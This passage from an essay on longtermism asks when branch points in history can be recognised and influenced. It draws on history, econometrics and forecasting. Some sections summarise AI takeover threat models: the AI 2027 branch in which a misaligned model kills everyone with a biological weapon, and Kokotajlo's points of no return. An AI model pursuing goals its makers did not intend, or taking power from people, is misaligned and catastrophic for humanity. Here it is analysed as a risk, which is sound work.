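If people stay on Earth, an effect that lasts ten times as long does ten times as much good. If they spread through space, extending an effect from 1,000 years to 10,000 multiplies the good it does by nearly 10,000, because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the time spent travelling. Most of the value is then far in the future, so an effect must last a long time to influence it. In the space scenario, spending on existential risk is the better choice if the chance that its effect is cancelled is below about 1.3 percent per century.

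These figures depend a lot on how much a million dollars can achieve. The donor in the earlier example cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, which is 50,000 times the reduction Tarsney assumes. With that figure, reducing existential risk would come out ahead by a factor of six at a 1 percent chance of cancellation, even if humanity stayed on Earth, but it would fall behind at 10 percent. In the Earthbound case, guesses about the size of the effect matter as much as guesses about how long it will last, and there is little evidence for either.

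Uncertainty about the rate of cancellation strengthens the case for trying to produce long-lasting effects. Suppose the chance that an effect is cancelled in any given century is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Its average life is 1,000 years at the higher rate and 100,000 at the lower, so its expected life is about 50,000 years. Averaging the rates instead would give about 5 percent and a life of only 2,000 years, which is too low. Tarsney finds that a one in a million chance of people both settling space and keeping the rate very low is enough to make reducing existential risk the better use of the money. He is uneasy about this result because almost all the expected value then comes from scenarios that will almost certainly never happen.

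The rate of cancellation may also fall over time instead of staying constant. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. If the chance of cancellation is 10 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the effect has about an 81 percent chance of never being cancelled, whereas at any constant rate above zero it would eventually be cancelled. Past rulers could not reliably extend their power in this way, partly because they died and their successors wanted other things. MacAskill expects new technology to remove such limits, above all by allowing AI systems to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

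### Is extinction different?

People who expect most effects to fade over time often make an exception for human extinction. Later generations can repeal a law or revive a forgotten idea, but nobody would be left to undo extinction. Tarsney thinks work on existential risk may therefore do more good than reforming institutions or values, since reforms are easier to undo and easier for someone else to achieve later. But humanity's survival may not last, and preventing a catastrophe in this century achieves much less if another kills everyone in the next.

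MacAskill questions whether even extinction is final. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would evolve high intelligence and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will remain habitable. Even if that never happened, he gives about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. On these estimates, some civilisation would probably live here even if humans died out, so preventing human extinction would mostly affect which one does.

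If both chances are one half, nobody replaces us in a quarter of cases. Someone who thinks a replacement civilisation would be as good as ours should then value preventing extinction about 75 percent less, the figure MacAskill gives as an example. For the donor who expected to save 100,000 future lives, this discount leaves 25,000, still a hundred times as many as malaria nets would save. The discount is smaller if replacements would be worse than us, and if they would be much better, preventing human extinction could do harm in expectation.

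The probabilities are guesses. Parfit thought it fairly likely that we are alone, and Tarsney cites research in which plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Tarsney considers it safe to assume that replacement civilisations appear no more than once in a million years. At that rate, replacement alone would only slightly weaken his case for reducing existential risk if people settle space, but on his cautious figures it would defeat the case if they stay on Earth.

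MacAskill's argument is awkward for people who think extinction is the only exception to our inability to predict what would make the long-run future better or worse, and who also want to prevent an AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so the future would not be empty. To consider this a long-run disaster, they must believe that the AI's civilisation would predictably be worse than ours. But then they cannot easily claim that nobody can predict which of two human futures would be better. They might answer that human futures are much more like one another than like a future controlled by AI. MacAskill doubts that this helps, because he thinks human futures that are equally easy to imagine could still differ enormously in value.

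## What history shows about turning points

Branch points are easier to look for in the past than in the future, because we know how things turned out. Political scientists who study institutions call them critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define one as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect a particular outcome than before or afterwards. The definition always applies to a particular institution, so a few years that transform a country's party system may leave its courts unchanged, and a single trade union can reach a critical juncture while the rest of the country is calm.

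In the urn model, the result builds up from many small events, and no single person decides it. Arthur imagined something similar on an island that has just imported its first cars, where drivers drift towards one side of the road because others already use it. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that governments usually decided which side people drove on. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, Germany, Poland and much of the rest of Europe. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore look for decisions by powerful people. They exclude cases where pressure builds steadily for decades because, even if the resulting change is sudden, nobody had unusual power over it at any one time.

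They measure how critical a juncture was by how far it raised the probability of the outcome, and by how long its effects lasted compared with the juncture itself:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the probability after it. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. In the paper's example, one decision made years in advance raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and another made a few hours before the event raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first part of the formula gives 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one, and the time factor widens this nearly sevenfold difference.

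They intend the formula as an aid to thought, and it would be hard to use as anything more. If the juncture in Korea was the night in the Pentagon, the time factor is about 10.3, but if it lasted until two states formed in 1948, the factor is 3.3. The logarithm is meant to stop remote events from automatically scoring highest, but it makes the score unsuitable for longtermists. A one-year juncture whose effects last a million years scores only twice as high as one whose effects last a thousand, whereas in Tarsney's Earthbound scenario the longer effect does a thousand times as much good. The score also ignores how good or bad the effects are, so a choice about which side of the road to drive on could score very highly.

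### Openings and what people do with them

A crisis does not determine how people will respond to it. In *What is a Critical Juncture?*, Soifer (2009) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints, from productive conditions, which send cases in different directions while the constraints are loose. In Korea, Japan's collapse was a permissive condition, and the choice of the 38th parallel as the dividing line was a productive one. Soifer adds that something must reinforce the divergence after the juncture ends, as two rival governments and a war did in Korea. These distinctions help because, according to *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, researchers often call an event a critical juncture without making clear what they mean.

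Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, shows why the distinction matters. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* recounts the historical sociologist Thomas Ertman's finding that people had demanded parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century. The demand grew in hard times and faded in prosperity or national emergencies, but produced no reform. Ertman attributes the Act to decisions a few politicians made between 1827 and 1835, above all Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Other scholars think the pressure had been building all along, in which case different decisions might have changed little except the date.

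Some researchers give even less weight to choices made during a crisis. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that large shocks magnify small existing differences between countries. Soifer takes no position on whether choices or prior conditions matter more. Knowing the answer would help altruists decide when to act. If prior conditions usually decide the outcome, the best time is before the crisis, when nothing may seem to be happening.

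### Near misses

Scholars often identify critical junctures by starting with a large change and tracing its causes. Capoccia and Kelemen object that a period can also be a critical juncture if people seriously considered a change, could have made it, and narrowly rejected it, leaving the old arrangements in place.

Leaving out such cases also leads to mistakes about causes. Suppose that ten democracies collapsed during economic crises and thirty others survived similar ones. Someone who studied only the ten that collapsed could mistake them for strong evidence that crises destroy democracies. In his work on Europe between the world wars, Capoccia compared democracies that broke down with those that survived, which helped him identify the decisions that made the difference.

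The problem may be worse for anyone interested in existential risk. The most valuable decisions in history may have prevented disasters, and historians have less reason to write about a war that never started. Counting near misses is also difficult, because someone must judge how near each one was.

### Disciplined counterfactuals

That judgement requires a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six rules for such claims in 1996, and *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses each of them. Anyone making such a claim should specify exactly what they are changing and which outcome they are asking about. The assumptions that connect the two must be consistent with each other and with the change. Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the change should alter as few well-established facts as possible. The assumptions should also fit accepted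 theory and accepted statistical findings, and they should have implications that can be checked against other evidence.

The economist Robert Fogel claimed that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways. He broke the rule about consistency by assuming that inventors would have produced cars sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that brings cars forward by fifty years should also produce railways. According to the wiki nLab, Elster proposed finding a point from which history could have continued without railways, probably around 1830, and following it from there.

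Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 is a good case for testing the rules. In March 1796, the House of Commons rejected William Wilberforce's abolition bill by 74 votes to 70. Wilberforce complained in his diary that enough of his supporters to carry it were at the opera. The antecedent is therefore clear and requires very little rewriting of history, since only a few members of Parliament need to attend the vote instead of the opera.

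Even if the Commons had passed the bill, it would quite likely have failed in the House of Lords, which had stalled when the Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792. If it had become law, it would have ended the British trade about eleven years early. British ships carried roughly 40,000 captives a year in that period, so perhaps 400,000 fewer people would have been transported on them, although traders from other countries would have taken some of these people. The difference to the people concerned would have been enormous, but by 1808 the law would have been the same either way. In Tarsney's model, the Act of 1807 cancels the bill's effect on the law.

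The larger question is whether abolition would have happened at all. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued that the British campaign was far from inevitable and owed much to the American Revolution. Imagining one small change to history does not test this well. Thomas Clarkson, who collected most of the campaign's evidence, took up the subject because Cambridge set it for a Latin essay prize in 1785. Without the prize, he might have become a clergyman. But Quakers had already petitioned Parliament in 1783 and made up nine of the twelve founders of the campaign's committee in 1787, so they would probably have found another investigator. Removing the Quakers or the American Revolution would test Brown's thesis better, but so much else would change that nobody could trace the consequences.

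The minimal-rewrite rule is therefore more useful for asking when abolition happened than whether it would have happened at all. Virmajoki argues that the rule isn't universal, because even a far-fetched change can identify a real cause. He still recommends it as practical advice, since we rarely have anything to compare a far-fetched scenario with, and as a way to show that an event was contingent.

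Other countries can sometimes supply the comparison, since a counterfactual in one country may be a fact in another, as Capoccia and Kelemen point out. They warn, however, that later decision-makers learn from earlier ones. Denmark announced in 1792, before Britain acted, that it would end its slave trade from 1803. This is weak evidence that abolition was coming anyway, because Danish officials were partly responding to the British campaign and expected Britain to abolish the trade soon. Abolition was evidently reversible, at least at first. France abolished slavery itself in 1794, after a revolt by enslaved people in its richest colony, and Napoleon restored it eight years later.

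A historian's general theory also influences their view of what would have happened otherwise. Eric Williams, who thought economic change had undermined slavery, would expect abolition with or without Clarkson. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought can produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is more comfortable with this and would map the possible histories that each theory allows.

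Claims that rest on long chains of events are the least reliable. nLab lists three reasons from the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow: many steps are unlikely to all occur, events are interconnected, and a further change may have effects that nobody can predict. If each of ten steps is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole chain is about 11 percent likely. A further change might also return history to its old course. For example, if the abolition campaign had started later, another abolition bill would have returned history to its old course.

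### Measuring how long effects last

Economists have tried to avoid such chains by comparing many places with different pasts. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn used shipping records and data on captives' ethnic origins to estimate how many people slave traders took from each African country between 1400 and 1900. He compared these numbers, relative to land area, with income per head in 52 countries in 2000. Countries that had lost ten times as many people for their size were about a fifth poorer. Since poverty might itself have encouraged the trade, Nunn also used each country's distance to the overseas slave markets, which he argued affected modern incomes only through the trade, to predict how many people it had lost. The estimated effect roughly doubled when he used these predictions.

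Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth looked further back in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. In the 1920s, mobs attacked Jews in about 8 percent of the towns where these massacres had taken place, compared with about 1 percent of towns that had medieval Jewish communities but no massacre. There were only about twenty of these later attacks, but Nazi votes and letters to an antisemitic newspaper followed the same pattern. The connection was much weaker in the Hanseatic League's trading cities and in places that had grown quickly, so the effect had faded in some towns within six centuries.

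Voigtländer and Voth use massacres of Jews in 1349 as an indicator of medieval antisemitism. Their result shows that an attitude can last for centuries, but not that preventing a massacre could have changed the 1920s, because the massacre may have been a symptom of local hatred rather than its origin.

Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) comes closer to isolating the effect of a decision. From 1573, the Spanish government forced communities within a boundary to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared modern households on either side of the boundary and found that those inside it consumed about 25 percent less, although the system had ended in 1812.

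The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many findings of this kind could be due to chance. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 52 countries provide far fewer than 52 independent observations. Two unrelated quantities that both vary smoothly across a map will often correlate by chance, and standard tests will show a strong relationship. Kelly took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced their historical variables with meaningless artificial data that varied smoothly in this way. In many cases the artificial data explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real historical data did.

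Voth replied in a survey of the field, *Persistence: Myth and Mystery* (2021), that the criticism applies to some studies more than others, which seems right. Nunn's comparison of whole countries is more exposed to it than Voigtländer and Voth's study of towns, because they also checked their results by matching towns with others nearby. Dell compares neighbours directly, but across only one boundary, so any other difference that followed it would look like an effect of forced labour. The econometricians Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson have since shown that the usual statistical corrections can fail when neighbouring places resemble each other strongly enough, and have proposed methods based on differences between places. Some effects have probably lasted for centuries, but the published estimates of their size deserve less confidence than the researchers claimed.

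### Whether anyone could tell at the time

All this research starts from outcomes that people at the time did not know. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even an observer with complete knowledge of the present could not identify the events that later historians would consider important, because an event's importance depends on what happens after it.

The historian Matthew Connelly, the sociologist Duncan Watts and several colleagues tested this idea in 2019 on almost two million cables to and from American diplomats between 1973 and 1979. Government historians later chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of American foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed when it was written, the team used labels such as its level of secrecy and whether it was meant for senior officials. The resulting score only weakly predicted which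 cables the historians chose. Scientific American reports that the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to enter the official record than the lowest-scoring ones.

The team then tried to pick out the historic cables of 1979. There were 168 among more than 320,000.

| Method | Cables selected | Correct | Historic cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score based on the original labels | 770 | 17 | 151 |
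| Machine learning, using the text as well | 200 | 27 | 141 |

Even using the labels worked about 40 times better than choosing at random, so Danto was wrong if he meant that nothing can be predicted. The machine-learning method was also better than it looks, because 83 of its 173 mistakes concerned the same subjects as its correct choices. But both methods missed most of the cables that mattered. One of these cables, which its author had filed as an unclassified administrative matter, was part of a review of the State Department's policy against employing gay people. Historians became interested in it because attitudes later changed.

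When labelling cables, diplomats overestimated their importance more often than they underestimated it, which Connelly attributes to "a kind of narcissism of the present." The study is only indirect evidence about branch points, however, because a diplomat who marks a cable urgent is not forecasting history, and historians may record a famous negotiation whose result was never in doubt. The study also compares judgements made only a few decades apart, and we can hardly expect people to do better over a thousand years.

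Li Si's advice to the ruler of Qin shows another kind of mistake. The conquest he urged succeeded, but the dynasty fell in 206 BC, only fifteen years after it united China, and a rival at court had him executed before then. The ideal of a single empire lasted far longer than the government he was trying to strengthen. We also know about his advice partly because Qin won. The historian Sima Qian recorded it more than a century later, and chroniclers had less reason to preserve any similar advice from ministers in the defeated states.

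### Effects longer than recorded history

The longest of these persistence studies covers about 600 of the roughly 5,000 years since writing began. Tarsney's comparison depends on whether an effect's chance of being cancelled is closer to 10 percent or 0.1 percent per century. At 10 percent, an effect has a 53 percent chance of lasting six centuries. At 1 percent the chance is 94 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 99.4 percent. Finding one effect that has lasted that long is therefore weak evidence against the 10 percent rate and almost no help in choosing between 1 percent and 0.1 percent.

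A larger sample would help. If researchers followed 100 independent effects for six centuries, they would expect about 47 cancellations at the highest rate, six at the middle one and fewer than one at the lowest. But they would have to choose the effects without knowing which had lasted, whereas economists have mostly studied effects they suspected had persisted. Even an ideal sample of this size could not distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.01 percent, because the most likely result at either rate is no cancellations. In Tarsney's space scenario, that difference changes the value of an action more than a thousandfold.

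History is also a poor guide when the conditions that kept something in place disappear. By 1700, slavery had appeared in written law for about 4,000 years. Gott's method, which estimates how long something will last from its age alone, would have given slavery about a 5 percent chance of ending within two centuries. By 1900, it was illegal throughout the Americas.

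## How to recognise a branch point before it has passed

Anyone who wants to influence a branch point must recognise it beforehand. A general feeling that something is important is a poor guide, as the diplomats who labelled their own cables showed. The definitions of a branch point and of influence suggest five more specific tests:

1. Several outcomes are still possible. If only one is, effort cannot change the result, however dramatic events look.
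2. A process is coming that will make one of the outcomes reinforce itself, as when buyers copy earlier buyers or a government uses each secure period to secure a longer one. Without such a process, later people can easily reverse what happens now.
3. The outcomes differ greatly in value. A keyboard layout can last for 150 years without mattering much.
4. Someone has a usable lever, which means an action open to them that would noticeably change the probabilities. Without one, even enormous stakes give nobody any influence.
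5. The people acting know enough to push in the right direction. Someone who is as likely to do harm as good achieves nothing in expectation.

All five are matters of degree, and the hardest part is usually finding a time when people have both a way to influence the outcome and enough knowledge.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this difficulty the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the harmful ones, the economy and society depend on it so much that it is extremely hard to control (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes harder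 because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and those who benefit from it obstruct any attempt to restrain it.

Some invented numbers show what this implies for timing. Suppose a campaign can shift the probability of the better outcome by 10 percentage points when a technology is new, by 6 points some years later, and by 1 point once it is everywhere. Suppose also that the campaigners' chance of pushing in the right direction is 50 percent at the start, 70 percent in the middle and 95 percent at the end. If a push in the wrong direction does equal harm, the expected gain is 0 points at the start, 2.4 in the middle and 0.9 at the end, so the best time to act is in the middle. But if early research raised the campaigners' initial chance of being right to 65 percent, the expected gain from acting at the start would be 3 points, more than from waiting.

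The dilemma has exceptions. CFCs were in wide use before anyone knew that they damage the ozone layer, yet in 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. It helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, which postpones the branch point until people know more.

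### Points of no return

People can also lose control before anything visible happens. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that people planning how to reduce the risk from AI should care about the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which could come years before AI systems hold political power. Kokotajlo gives three examples in which that day has already passed, although no AI has beaten humans in a war or an election. In the first, a company has built a very capable AI and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and competitors who cannot be persuaded of the danger will soon release their own. In the second, weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development. In the third, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government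 will take the risk seriously.

The last chance to prevent an event can come years before the event itself, which matters for anyone making long plans. A student who expects an AI takeover in fifteen years might spend eight years training to prevent it, but if the point of no return is six years away, they will finish training two years too late.

A critic argued in the comments on the post that a point of no return exists only relative to the actions available to someone. When it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground, for example, depends on how strong a net you have. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had defined the point of no return by what a particular "we" can do. The critic also doubted that influence ever disappears at an identifiable moment, since some of it might have been lost when OpenAI was founded, or in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not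 drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo replied that he meant the time by which people will have lost most of the influence they have today.

A reader of *AI timelines and points of no return* made a related objection to defining the point of no return by a lack of political will to switch AI systems off, which is that political will can return. Together these objections suggest that it is more useful to ask when each option will expire than to look for one date, because a treaty, a technical fix and a public campaign may have different deadlines.

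### Asking what would change a forecast

Deadlines don't help much if people don't know what to watch for. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for finding the events that would be most informative about a distant outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, for about an hour each.

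The interviewers began by asking for the probability of extinction. They then asked for an event that was at least 10 percent likely to happen in the near future, such as by 2030, and would greatly change this estimate. They also asked what the new estimate would be if the event happened. They repeated this for later dates, which produced a branching tree of events. Afterwards, the team turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to have a definite answer.

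They scored each question by how much uncertainty its answer would be expected to remove:

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the present probability of extinction, q is the probability of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of extinction if the event does and does not happen. H measures uncertainty, and is zero for a probability of 0 or 1 and highest for one half.

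Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent, and would raise that to 30 percent if a certain event happened or lower it to 5 percent if it didn't. If the event has a 20 percent chance of happening, learning whether it happens removes about 14 percent of the forecaster's uncertainty on average. For an event that would raise the risk to 90 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, the average reduction is less than 6 percent. The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, which may be a common mistake when looking for branch points.

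Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of the questions. Those due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI from forecasting websites. Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They had screened most of their own for informativeness, largely using quick ratings from the same eight people, but chose the others for popularity. The screening was also unreliable, since the question that eventually scored highest, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, had failed the screening.

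Even the answer to that question would remove only 6.3 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, so none of the events they considered would come close to settling the matter for them. A small group of experts who were more worried about AI thought they would learn most from whether anyone had built a safe AGI by 2070. Knowing this would remove 14.7 percent of their uncertainty, but only 0.4 percent of the superforecasters'. People who disagree about a danger may therefore also disagree about what would count as a sign of it.

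These scores measure what forecasters expect would change their minds. Nobody can compare them with what does change their minds until the first questions resolve in 2030. Many participants also found the task hard, and their first answers often implied that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill faster by using language models instead of people. For each of 293 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, a model had to propose a smaller question that would be answered within a 30-day window and would shift the odds. The researchers then compared the market price the day before the answer with the price the day after. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models scored 0.016 bits of information,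 only slightly better than the 0.007 scored by a baseline that picked a moment at random. Reber and colleagues also asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree about, and the predictions matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. People may do better than these models, but it would be unwise to assume so without a similar test.

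An event can be informative even if nobody can influence it. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events to cause or prevent extinction, so a high-scoring event might only be a good indicator. It may also come too late. If AI has already caused large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments have responded badly, the point of no return may have passed. Someone using the method to find branch points would also need to ask who could change each event's probability and what people could still do afterwards.

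### Scenarios that fork

A scenario with alternative endings can answer both questions, because its writers have to say who decides what, and when. The best-known example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and started over many times. Once they had an ending in which companies race ahead, they went back and wrote a second branch.

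The AI Futures Project's story forks when a fictional company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its most capable model has goals its makers did not intend. In one branch, the company carries on, and once there are enough robots to run the economy, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a type of AI whose reasoning people can read. They build a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company leaders and officials, who gain power over everyone else.

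A branching scenario has several advantages over a single forecast. It identifies a decision that could change the outcome (whether the company keeps using the model) and the knowledge needed to make that decision well (evidence about the model's goals). It also shows how the branches differ in value, including the risk of tyranny in the better one. The writers say the better ending was harder to write because they had to reach it from such a difficult starting point, which may suggest that the most useful opportunities to intervene come before the branch point.

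But writers decide where a fork goes, and a vivid decision in a committee room makes better reading than a slow loss of options. The real world may never reach this fork, since every earlier step in the story also has to happen. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shows how much depends on the assumptions. It gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind and reconsiders whether the company would discover the problem and shut the model down. With so small a lead, even a short pause would sacrifice much of the company's advantage, so the same people would have much less power to change the outcome.

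Scenarios are difficult to score for accuracy because only one branch can happen and the story gives neither a probability. Planners can make scenarios easier to check by attaching observable triggers to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests, for example, that people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Agreeing on such a trigger in advance makes it harder to explain the evidence away when it arrives.

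### Statistical warning signs

Scientists who study lakes, climates and animal populations have looked for a warning sign that they can detect without knowing what is causing the change. They call it "critical slowing down", which means that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A ball in a bowl works the same way. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return to the bottom after a knock, and eventually a small knock sends it over the edge. Many systems seem to behave like this before they tip into a new state.

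In the simplest model, a fraction a of each disturbance remains one period later, while new random shocks of equal average size keep arriving. The system's variance is then proportional to 1/(1 − a²), which is 1.3 if half of each disturbance remains, 5.3 if 90 percent remains, and about 50 if 99 percent remains. Because a rises toward 1 as the tipping point approaches, someone who measures the system regularly should see larger and longer swings.

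But swings also grow by chance, which can cause false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) examined the trade-off between missed events and false alarms in simulations that deliberately favoured the method. A variance-based indicator sensitive enough to detect 90 percent of approaching transitions had a false alarm rate of 49 percent. If one system in twenty is approaching a tipping point, an alarm from this indicator raises the probability from 5 percent to only about 9 percent.

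Testing the method on past collapses can make it look better than it is. A stable system sometimes collapses by chance, and *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that data from before such a collapse can have the same statistical pattern as data from a system approaching a real tipping point. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed will find many of these false warning signs. Studying only the democracies that broke down is a similar mistake.

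Some laboratory results are more encouraging. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes an experiment on an apparatus in which heat and sound can suddenly begin to reinforce each other. The indicators gave no false warnings, but the faster the experimenters changed the conditions, the less warning they got. Results outside the laboratory have been mixed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signals were of no practical use in predicting the collapse of honey bee colonies. It cites a study in which warning signals falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice, and another on how analysts might miss such signals in currency prices.

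The method is even less suited to political or technological branch points. It needs a long series of regular measurements of the same quantity under slowly changing conditions, but a new technology has a short record and may develop quickly. A decision by a few officials may give no statistical warning. Even a correct alarm would show only that a change is near, not whether the new state would be better or who could prevent the change.

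### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

The early years of the nuclear age are a good case for the five tests, because many people at the time believed they were at a branch point. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the world's dangerous nuclear materials and plants. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union rather than immediate punishment. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch added automatic penalties for violations and proposed that no country be able to veto them.

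On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The Soviets wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. Baruch's plan would have required them to admit intrusive inspectors in return for what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes as little more than a promise that America would eventually disarm. In December, ten members of the commission approved the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so it had no prospect of being carried out. Talks continued without success, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

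| Test | What people could know in 1946 | What became clear later |
|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes possible | The American monopoly was temporary; international control, an arms race and war all seemed possible | Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 |
| Self-reinforcing process | Each side's bombs would give the other a reason to build more | The world had more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s |
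| Difference in value | Two bombs had killed more than 100,000 people | Hydrogen bombs were hundreds of times as powerful, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 |
| Usable lever | Truman could choose the terms of the offer, but needed Soviet consent | Spies had already given the Soviets detailed information about the bomb's design |
| Knowledge of what to do | Advisers disagreed about whether strict penalties would make control work or make agreement impossible | Nobody knows whether milder terms would have succeeded |

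An informed person in 1946 could see that the stakes were enormous and that an arms race would be hard to stop. A group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck had predicted such a race in June 1945, before anyone had exploded a bomb. It was less clear how soon the Soviets would have one. In 1944, the government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that America's lead might last only three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need twenty. In July 1949, eight weeks before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

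The 1946 attempt to bring atomic weapons under international control fits Collingridge's dilemma badly, because everyone had seen what the technology could do before more than one country possessed it. This made drastic proposals respectable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support in such conditions, although the support may be shallow. An extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that other technologies may not do such visible harm before people try to govern them. The obstacle in 1946 was a lack of leverage, since the Americans could improve their offer but could not make Stalin accept it.

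Most of the chance of agreement had probably disappeared by the vote in December 1946, before the Soviet test, and neither side moved much after that vote. Stalin's order of August 1945 may have made agreement very unlikely even before Baruch presented his plan. American officials did not know about that order, however, so it would be unfair to judge them as if they had.

The plan's failure doesn't show that they had no influence either. Suppose an official in the spring of 1946 reasonably believed that Baruch's terms had a 5 percent chance of leading to effective control and that milder terms had a 10 percent chance. Pushing for the milder terms would have been well worth the effort, even though they would probably fail. But if milder terms also made secret cheating easier, an agreement on those terms might have left the world less safe than no agreement, and the official would have needed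 to know how likely that was before deciding what to push for.

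## Are we likely to live at the most influential time?

In 1946, people judged the importance of their moment from what they knew about bombs and the Soviet Union. MacAskill thinks that anyone making a similar judgement about the whole of history should start more crudely, by asking how likely we are to be among the few most influential people who will ever live, before looking at any evidence about our own time.

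He answers that we are extremely unlikely to live at the most influential time, and that nobody has given strong enough evidence to overcome this. Separately, he argues from history that influence, by which he means the expected good that one more unit of direct spending can do, has grown as people have learned more, so he expects later people to have more of it than we do.

### The base-rate argument

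MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, in a civilisation with an astronomical number of members. To make this precise, he suggests asking whether you and I are among the top million. The claim is about people alive today rather than the next few centuries, the period Parfit discussed.

His first premise is what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your reference class. If a population has n members and m of them have some property, your starting probability of having it is m/n. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot with no other evidence should put the chance of being one of the country's hundred funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

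The second premise is that the population is enormous. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years, which is enough time for 10,000 trillion people at a billion per century. If our descendants also settle one in a thousand of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, with as many people around each, there will be a trillion trillion people. The chance of being among the top million is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only 100 trillion people are still to come, as in the earlier donor example, the chance is 1 in 100 million.

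The third premise is that our evidence is too weak to overcome such odds. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

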